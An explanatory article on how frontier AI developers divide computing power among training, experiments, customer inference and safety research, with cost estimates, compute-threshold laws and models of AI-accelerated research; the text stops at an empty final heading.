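# How AI developers divide their computing power, and what it means for safety research and new researchers

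## What compute is and what it is used for

Compute is the computing power that people use to build and run artificial intelligence. It comes from thousands of specialized chips in data centers, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and comparable designs from Google and Amazon. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has a limited stock of these chips at any moment. All its AI work draws on that stock, including training new models, trying out ideas, answering customers' questions and testing for dangerous behavior. How a company divides the stock affects how fast its models improve, how many people can use them and how closely anyone studies their risks.

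A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running data through the function and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. Both consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers, so the same units can measure both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, with human skill necessary for all three. It also notes that models have consistently gained abilities as developers trained them with more compute.

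### The units

The smallest unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure the amount of work, and FLOP per second measure speed. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard for comparison, has a theoretical top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, a short and fairly imprecise format.

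Companies rent and schedule chips by time, so the practical unit of compute is the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). No chip sustains its top speed for long, because it spends part of each second waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of top speed that a job achieves. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 35 million chip-hours, or about fifteen days on 100,000 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run costs $70 million. That price is realistic for the recent past. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), assumes that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 for an hour of H100-class computing in 2024. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

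Fleets mix chips of very different speeds, so analysts convert the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each one's top speed by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, while Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53. An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or somewhat over 460,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses only peak speed and leaves out memory size and the speed of links between chips, which matter more for some jobs. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore deliver different amounts of useful work.

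### What the chips do

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the version of a model that a company releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas about architecture, data or training method in experiments, usually at smaller scale. Many of these experiments lead to nothing that customers see. Developers also use compute to make data. Models write, rewrite and filter text for later models to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, which is inference even though its purpose is training. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well.

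Serving customers is inference too, through chat applications, coding tools and the interfaces that let other companies' software call a model. A developer's own staff use the same models, increasingly as agents that write and run code with little supervision, and this internal use competes with customer use for chips. Evaluation also uses compute, because testers run a model through many tasks before and after release to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Misuse monitoring runs alongside customer traffic, using classifiers (usually smaller models) that scan requests and answers for signs of, say, an attempted cyberattack. Safety research needs chips for its own training runs and experiments, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest or tracing how a model produces an answer.

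Some chips are idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public accounts of compute use, lists the usual reasons: spare machines kept in case others fail, downtime, and new racks not yet in use.

These uses partly overlap, which makes published figures hard to compare. Dean and Larsen count evaluations, internal coding agents and reinforcement-learning attempts as internal inference, then divide that inference by whether it helps to make models more capable. An agent that writes training code therefore counts as both inference and capability research. They also separate out customer traffic that a company later trains on, because those chip-hours serve a customer and later contribute to a future model. Another analyst could define these categories differently and get different shares from the same logs.

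### Following one chip-hour

In a given hour, an H100 chip might serve customers or help train a model. If it serves customers, it holds all or part of a released model in memory and processes requests as they arrive. If it belongs to a training run, it holds part of an unfinished model and constantly exchanges results with thousands of other chips. Engineers could switch it from one job to the other partway through, but the two jobs would then have to share the hour. Any time the chip sits idle can't be saved for later, and the rent is still due.

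The same holds if the alternative is an experiment, an evaluation or a safety study. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of the problem, puts it in one line:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, s is the share for safety research, and i is the share for customers. One more percentage point for safety has to come out of x or i. Growth eases this constraint over time. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent share has twice as much compute half a year later. But at any given time, extra chips for the team still have to come from capability research or customers.

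The results of a chip-hour can serve several purposes, even though the hour itself can serve only one. A safety experiment may produce a technique that also makes models more capable, and Gan treats this spillover as one of the main uncertainties in any rule about compute shares.

### How far chips can move between uses

According to Anthropic, most chips can do more than one kind of work. This flexibility makes the equation matter more in practice. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic called its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. According to Gan, who quotes the passage, the company also plans and assesses compute in total instead of workload by workload.

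Moving work around such a pool takes a lot of engineering because chips from different makers need different low-level software. Forlini (2026), citing the same filing in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic built a software layer that assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud providers. The company says this took years of heavy investment.

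The filing also warns of the opposite risk: if Anthropic's needs change, its leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit them poorly. Large training runs work best on chips with very fast connections to one another, whereas smaller groups of chips in many places can handle customers' requests. A site ordered for one purpose may therefore be less useful for the other. Long contracts make such mistakes expensive. Forlini puts Anthropic's total commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years, and the leases for the company's own data centers run for five.

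A developer may also not control all of its compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to shift the chips behind such services to research. It estimates that these chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Budgets also slow the movement of chips between uses within a company. Lennart Heim, a lead author of the paper on computing power and governance, said research and deployment compete for the same chips, and wondered whether companies run experiments at night when fewer people use ChatGPT. An unnamed reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk objected that companies can't shift chips between the two nearly so easily. The reader said each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time. (This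 doesn't imply high utilization in the sense above, since a chip can be busy all day and still run at 40 percent of its top speed.) An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this one is compatible with what Anthropic told investors, because managers can redraw the budgets of a common pool every few months while each team has a fixed budget in any given week.

### How much compute the largest developers have

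Few developers publish how many chips they use. The most systematic outside estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers the compute that five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
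| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These are chips in use, regardless of who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while the labs at Google and Meta draw on their parent companies' far larger fleets.

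The quality of the evidence varies by row. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it uses had an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using the mix of products Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table. The main evidence for Anthropic is a leaked memo in which OpenAI put its competitor's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and Epoch AI widened the range because OpenAI may have been biased. Google and Meta are difficult to estimate because it is unclear which chips to count. Both also run large systems that choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents chips to outsiders. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the first two rows is close to a guess.

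Together the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of these were running, and OpenAI alone accounted for 10 to 15 percent. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of that total. If the delay is six months, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. The remainder probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and work on images, biology and robotics.

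These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a competitor, so the ranking for the end of 2025 is a poor guide to the end of 2026.

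### Why policy researchers treat compute as a lever

Compute appeals to people who want to govern AI partly because outsiders can make such estimates. The paper by Sastry and colleagues, which is the standard statement of the case for governing AI through compute, begins by contrasting chips with data, algorithms and trained models. A chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time, whereas the other three are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and use without depriving anyone else.

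The paper derives several practical advantages from this. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Access is excludable because a seller or a government can keep chips from a particular buyer, which is far harder to do with an idea. Compute can be measured fairly objectively, for example in operations per second. The supply chain is also concentrated. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips, make them and build the machines that print their circuits, so a rule that binds only a few firms can affect almost everyone. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments could use compute to see who is developing what, steer resources toward beneficial work and enforce limits. The United States had already acted on part of this reasoning when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022.

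The paper sets out several weaknesses in the approach, and its authors disagree about which policies would be wise. The amount of compute behind a model is only a rough proxy for what the model can do. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and some dangerous specialized models may need little of it. Close monitoring could expose private data or trade secrets, and control over chips could concentrate power.

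Policies on how a company divides its compute face a further difficulty. Outsiders can use power lines and sales records to estimate roughly how many chips a developer has, but can learn very little from them about what the chips are doing. A cloud provider can often tell training from inference. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan notes, because the two can look alike at the hardware level and are sometimes the same work. The public depends on companies' own records for that distinction, and companies have only begun to publish them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed compute allocation as one of three things developers should measure for the public, along with the share of AI research performed by AI and the oversight of AI agents, and released its own first snapshot.

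## How AI companies divide their compute

Most of what outsiders know about how AI companies divide their compute comes from financial documents. Journalists obtained OpenAI's 2024 figures from documents the company had prepared for investors. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Anthropic published its own in a US filing that October. Because these documents measure compute in dollars, nearly every known share is a share of spending. The broadest division in the accounts is between inference for customers and research and development (R&D), which covers final training runs, experiments, data generation and models that the company never releases.

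### Research and customers

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times*. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, one year's share of a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. This brought its estimate to about $5 billion for R&D (training and research combined), roughly three quarters of the total, and $2 billion for inference. Epoch AI combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

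Several things could change that share. The investor papers date from September 2024, so the last quarter's figures are projections. The two-year schedule is a guess, and a four-year schedule would raise R&D to $7 billion and its share to 80 percent. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI compared its total with OpenAI's finances and found that revenue of about $3.7 billion and the reported heavy losses would fit compute spending of around $6 billion. This supports the total much more than the way it is split.

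Epoch AI compiled 2025 figures for three other developers. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Anthropic's come from *The Information*, which reported that the company spent $4.1 billion training its models and had a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion. Epoch AI counted the other 60 percent of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. This overstates inference spending if serving customers involves other costs.

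| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's R&D share is so high mainly because it had few customers to serve. Its revenue for the half-year was $27 million. OpenAI's R&D share fell as its business grew. R&D took about half of its compute spending in 2025, according to a later Epoch AI estimate that Gan cites.

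Anthropic's own accounts are a better source than press reports, and they extend into 2026. Gan calculated from them that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62 percent and 73 percent for everything else. The 2025 result is close to the 60 percent in the table, which is some reassurance about the press reports. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts total compute spending for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, so at most about $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers.

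"Everything else" covers more than research. It includes the free version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and staff use of Claude unrelated to building models. The research it covers also includes safety research. Gan accepts that the true share for research could be below 64 percent, a level that matters in his economic model. The 73 percent figure therefore limits the share that paying customers received, but is weaker evidence of how much went to making models more capable.

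Anthropic's spending has since jumped. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. That brought the total for the first nine months to $18.8 billion, against $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that these costs rose from about 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 percent in the third. Anthropic attributed the resulting fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute. It paid higher prices for this compute, so part of the increase in spending did not buy more chips.

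According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's publications, OpenAI's compute budget is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic's third-quarter spending, multiplied by four, comes to almost $40 billion. At these growth rates, the way a company divides its compute can change substantially between the date of a financial statement and its publication.

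### Final training runs

The final training run gets more attention than any other part of R&D. It consists of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and shapes the model's skills and behavior. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of these runs with all R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in the year studied (about $480 million), 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million (about $32 million) and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million (about $27 million).

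The R&D totals come from company documents or reports about them. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They listed the models that each company released, allowed a delay of one quarter between spending and release, and looked up how many operations each model's training took. They then converted operations into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

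The bracket gives the useful operations in one chip-hour. Most of the Chinese models in the sample trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links between chips. Its peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, half of what the H100 reaches with the shorter 8-bit format. For a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 25 percent utilization and two dollars an hour:

- 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600 ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per chip-hour
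- 3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.4 million chip-hours
- 3.4 million × $2 ≈ $6.7 million

Neither utilization nor price is known exactly. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization between 15 and 35 percent for pre-training and a price between $1.50 and $3. The example run costs $3.6 million at the favorable end of both ranges and $16.9 million at the unfavorable end. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, which lowers utilization. The article's main text gives a utilization range of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, while the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. A run at 5 percent costs five times as much per operation as one at 25 percent. To combine these uncertainties, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random sets of values and recalculated the total each time. Within each draw, they used the same utilization and price for every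 model because they thought both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in one model's cost therefore don't cancel errors in another's.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. The company published too little about Hailuo 02 for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, but this estimate is too low because it removes Hailuo's final runs and leaves the research behind them in the R&D total. The R&D total is also uncertain, because Denain and Wu give $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while Epoch AI's other compilation gives $142 million for just the last three. If the shorter period is correct, the four-quarter total was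 higher and the share for final runs lower. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only fees to outside compute providers and omits hardware that the company owns, which also makes the share for final runs look larger than it was.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share differently, because it had better information about the size of the data center behind GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, than about the number of operations used to train it. It assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values give a cost of $130 million and the high values almost $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. MiniMax's final runs would have to cost more than twice the central estimate to reach half of its R&D total. The finding that final runs are a minority of R&D compute is therefore much more certain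 than any of the three percentages.

These are shares of spending, and shares of operations would look different. Engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy for weeks, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs take 10 percent of R&D spending at 40 percent utilization, and the rest of R&D runs at 20 percent, final runs perform about 18 percent of the operations. Comparing a company's R&D budget with a model's published FLOP count without allowing for this difference could easily produce an error of a factor of two.

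Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively more on final runs. Such companies can learn which ideas work from publications, rumors or the outputs of better models, and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and estimates for only three companies, with wide error ranges, are not enough to tell whether the pattern is real. If the idea is right, the cost of a final run is a fair estimate of the cost of copying a frontier model but far below the cost of developing one.

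### Why training and inference cost similar amounts

Apart from Z.ai, none of these companies uses ten times as much compute for R&D as for inference, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* offers an explanation, which starts from the observation that serving OpenAI's customers for a year took roughly as much compute as training one large model, although there is no obvious reason the two should match. At the time, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, or 36 trillion a year. A large model was trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

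Epoch AI's explanation is that a developer can often get the same quality of answer by using more compute for either training or inference. It can train a small model on more data than usual, so that each answer takes little compute. Or it can train less and use more compute per answer, for example by letting the model reason at length or by generating many attempts and keeping the best. For example, a company might use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute lets it cut inference to a tenth with no loss of quality, it can use 10 units for each, and its total falls from 101 units to 20. A company with the opposite imbalance would reduce its total by training less and using more compute for inference.

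A short calculation gives the best mix. Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for inference over the model's life, for a fixed number of requests. Suppose ability depends on T·Iᵃ, where a expresses how much a percentage increase in inference is worth relative to the same increase in training. To reach a required level C as cheaply as possible:

T·Iᵃ = C, so the total is T + I = C·I⁻ᵃ + I

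Setting the derivative with respect to I to zero: −a·C·I⁻ᵃ⁻¹ + 1 = −aT/I + 1 = 0, so **I = aT**

With a = 1, the company should divide its compute equally between training and inference. With a = 0.5, inference should get half as much as training, or one third of the total. For a budget of 300 units, that means 200 for training and 100 for inference. An equal division of 150 and 150 would reach a lower level of ability, which the company could have reached with about 283 units divided in the best way. Because being somewhat off makes little difference, companies can depart from the rule for other reasons.

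Both values of *a* are realistic. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research in which ten times more inference improved results about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, which corresponds to a value of *a* between roughly 0.5 and 1. For either training or inference to use more than ten times as much compute as the other, *a* would have to be below 0.1 or above 10, and Epoch AI found no evidence for such values.

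The rule holds for spending even when an operation costs more in inference than in training, which is common because chips answering requests often sit idle while data loads from memory. If prices differ, the same derivation still gives a spending ratio of *a*, but the ratio of operations shifts toward the cheaper use.

Other assumptions are shakier. The trade-off has limits. Ord notes that gains from extra inference often level off after a few factors of ten, and a company that has exhausted every way of making answers cheaper may find that inference dominates its costs anyway. The calculation also assumes that a developer knows future demand when it trains the model. It's also unclear what T should include. If every dollar spent on the final training run requires nine dollars of experiments, training costs ten times as much as the final run, and inference spending should match all R&D spending.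 If experiments cost the same regardless of the size of the final run, only the final run belongs in the comparison. OpenAI's 2024 figures don't show which reading is right, because the $1.8 billion it spent on inference lies between the roughly $0.5 billion it spent on final runs and the $5 billion it spent on R&D.

The split also depends on timing, particularly for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Suppose a developer eventually spends as much on serving each model as on creating it, but the serving comes a year later and all budgets quadruple every year. Each year it then spends four dollars on the next model for every dollar on serving the current one, so R&D takes 80 percent. With a delay of six months, R&D takes 67 percent. Anthropic's figure of at least 73 percent falls between the two. Its R&D share may therefore reflect rapid growth more than a decision to favor research over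 customers. If growth slows, the share for customers should rise.

### A newer model with a smaller final run

Developers face a similar trade-off within training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how this trade-off reversed a long trend. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding.

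Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then developers learned to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and cost much less because post-training started from a low level. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. The reduction varies with the test used to measure performance.

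OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, that would have taken more experiments, specially prepared data and time than the company could manage while Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This reduced compute only for the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

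Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon stop being a small addition. After that, tripling it would nearly triple the compute for the whole run. Signs of this had appeared by mid-2025. Ord reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, or about 10²⁶ FLOP for post-training alone. Still, for one generation, the final run shrank while ability and total R&D spending rose, which is a problem for laws that judge models by their training compute.

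### Laws based on training compute

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. At 25 percent utilization and two dollars an hour on 16-bit H800s, a run at the European threshold costs about $22 million and one at the Californian threshold about $225 million. (The earlier figure of $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP assumed 8-bit numbers and higher utilization.)

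Both laws count more than pre-training compute. The European count is cumulative, and the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, list synthetic data generation and fine-tuning alongside pre-training. The Californian count adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. A developer therefore can't get under either threshold just by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Whether synthetic data generation counts is less clear in California, because the definition doesn't explicitly include it. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data.

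Neither definition counts experiments that train separate, unreleased models. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs accounted for about a tenth of R&D compute spending, so the legal count would have left out most of the compute behind its models. This omission matters because developers use experiments to find better methods, which can make a model more capable at the same FLOP count. Ranking GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by training compute, for example, would put them in the wrong order for many tasks.

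OpenAI's first reasoning models are an example of how this could happen near a threshold. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumed that the reasoning training for o1 and the early version of o3 added between 1 and 30 percent to the compute of their base model, presumably GPT-4o or a smaller version of it. The highest values give a total of 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The base model's compute alone would probably put a model like this over the European threshold, and the model would stay below the Californian one despite a large gain in mathematics and coding.

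Running a model for longer creates a different gap, because people can add inference after the legal count is complete. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be below both thresholds. If ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more pre-training, then a hundred times more inference is worth roughly nine to a hundred times more. The model might then perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and possibly above the Californian one. This is an upper range, because it assumes that the gains continue across a hundredfold increase in inference and that extra reasoning helps with the task. Ord expects the largest benefits in work with many steps and where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

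The compute needed for each answer also limits how widely anyone could use such a model. If every answer takes a hundred times the compute, a given stock of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Offering that level of ability to millions of customers would be expensive for a company, but someone who needs good answers to a few questions, for example about making a biological weapon, would pay much less. Thresholds on training compute are therefore weakest against misuse in which a few answers could do a lot of harm.

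The obvious fixes to compute thresholds have problems too. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each user runs a model, which a regulator can't know when the model is released. A threshold on total R&D compute would include experiments, but a company's R&D budget supports many models. California's revenue test is already a step toward regulating by company. It separates large developers from small ones without requiring anyone to decide which experiment contributed to which model.

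In their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They argued that regulators should use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it from the planned size of a run, before the model exists, and outsiders can roughly check it against the chips and time used. A high threshold also spares the great majority of developers any paperwork, and those above it can afford an evaluation. Ord, who thinks that inference weakens the approach, agrees that thresholds became important partly because nobody had a workable alternative.

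How much a threshold's errors matter depends on whether they can be corrected. In Europe, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can contest its classification, and the European Commission can designate a dangerous model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. A regulator can designate a model below the threshold only after learning what it can do, so someone must first have tested it with enough inference compute to reveal its abilities.

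## How experiment compute and research labor set the pace of progress

Final training runs take a minority of R&D compute, and much of the rest goes to experiments, which developers run to find methods that get more ability out of each operation. Analysts call the result software progress and measure it by how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter puts the fall at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. Software progress needs labor, from people and increasingly from AI agents, and chips to test the ideas they produce. The future pace of AI development depends heavily on whether plentiful AI labor can make up for scarce chips.

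### From an idea to a final run

Suppose a researcher thinks a new way of filtering training data would make a model better at programming. Someone has to write the filter and a test that can detect any improvement. The team then trains two small models, one with the filter and one without. If the filter helps, the team repeats the comparison with larger models, and if the advantage persists, the team uses the filter in the next final training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's own work, describes a similar loop and notes that a failure at any step can delay all the others.

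People still choose most of the ideas. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents generate is high-level planning. Interviews in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a second account that the company published in November, suggest that this may be changing. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers said humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pre-training the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas.

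Until recently, writing the code was often the slow step. One Anthropic researcher recalled that colleagues left some ideas untested because each took a day or two to code (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Agents now do much of this work, but their success varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

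The supply of chips limits test runs, especially larger ones. At 25 percent utilization and two dollars an hour for an H800, a run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $2,200 and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about $2.2 million. Agents can make it easy to write a thousand experiments of the smaller size, but one run of the larger size still takes as much compute as all of them together.

Developers can't rely on small runs alone, because an idea's value can change with scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many methods look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. The opposite also happens. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019, seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models with memory to spare, but Epoch AI recounts that it became crucial once models grew. One study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models,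 needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A team that tested only at the smaller size would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage at the larger one.

### A model with two inputs

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for how labor and chips combine in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its Mythos Preview model:

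S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

S is the rate of software progress, L is research labor and C is R&D compute, each as a multiple of its starting level. The exponents are elasticities, so one percent more labor makes progress 0.55 percent faster. Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas production function. Two cases show how it works:

- Labor doubles and compute stays fixed: S = 2^0.55 × 1 ≈ 1.46
- Both double: S = 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

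Without more chips, twice the labor makes progress 46 percent faster. Doubling compute alone would make it 37 percent faster.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not measurements. Greenblatt also considers it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. Doubling labor would raise the rate of progress by 62 percent in the first case and 23 percent in the second. The formula may fail if either input changes by more than about a factor of 30. It also describes the rate at one moment and doesn't account for improvements becoming harder to find.

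In this formula, a labor value of L = 4 means that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Having four times as many employees would help much less, because people have to coordinate and some steps must follow others. Agents that write 90 percent of the code don't raise L to 10, because coding is only part of the job.

Software is also only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of that progress to software and one third to larger training runs. If L rises to 4 and everything else stays on trend, software progress becomes 2.14 times as fast and overall progress becomes about 1.76 times as fast (2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3). Doubling the overall pace would take an L of about 5.3.

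Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the current value of L, with Mythos Preview, was 1.55. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps only with coding, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives L = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. Kwa lowered this figure because AI tends to write longer code for the same function and some of the new code may be barely useful. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress would be about 1.3 times as fast with an L of 1.55 and 1.7 times as fast with an L of 2.5.

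### When chips cap the gain

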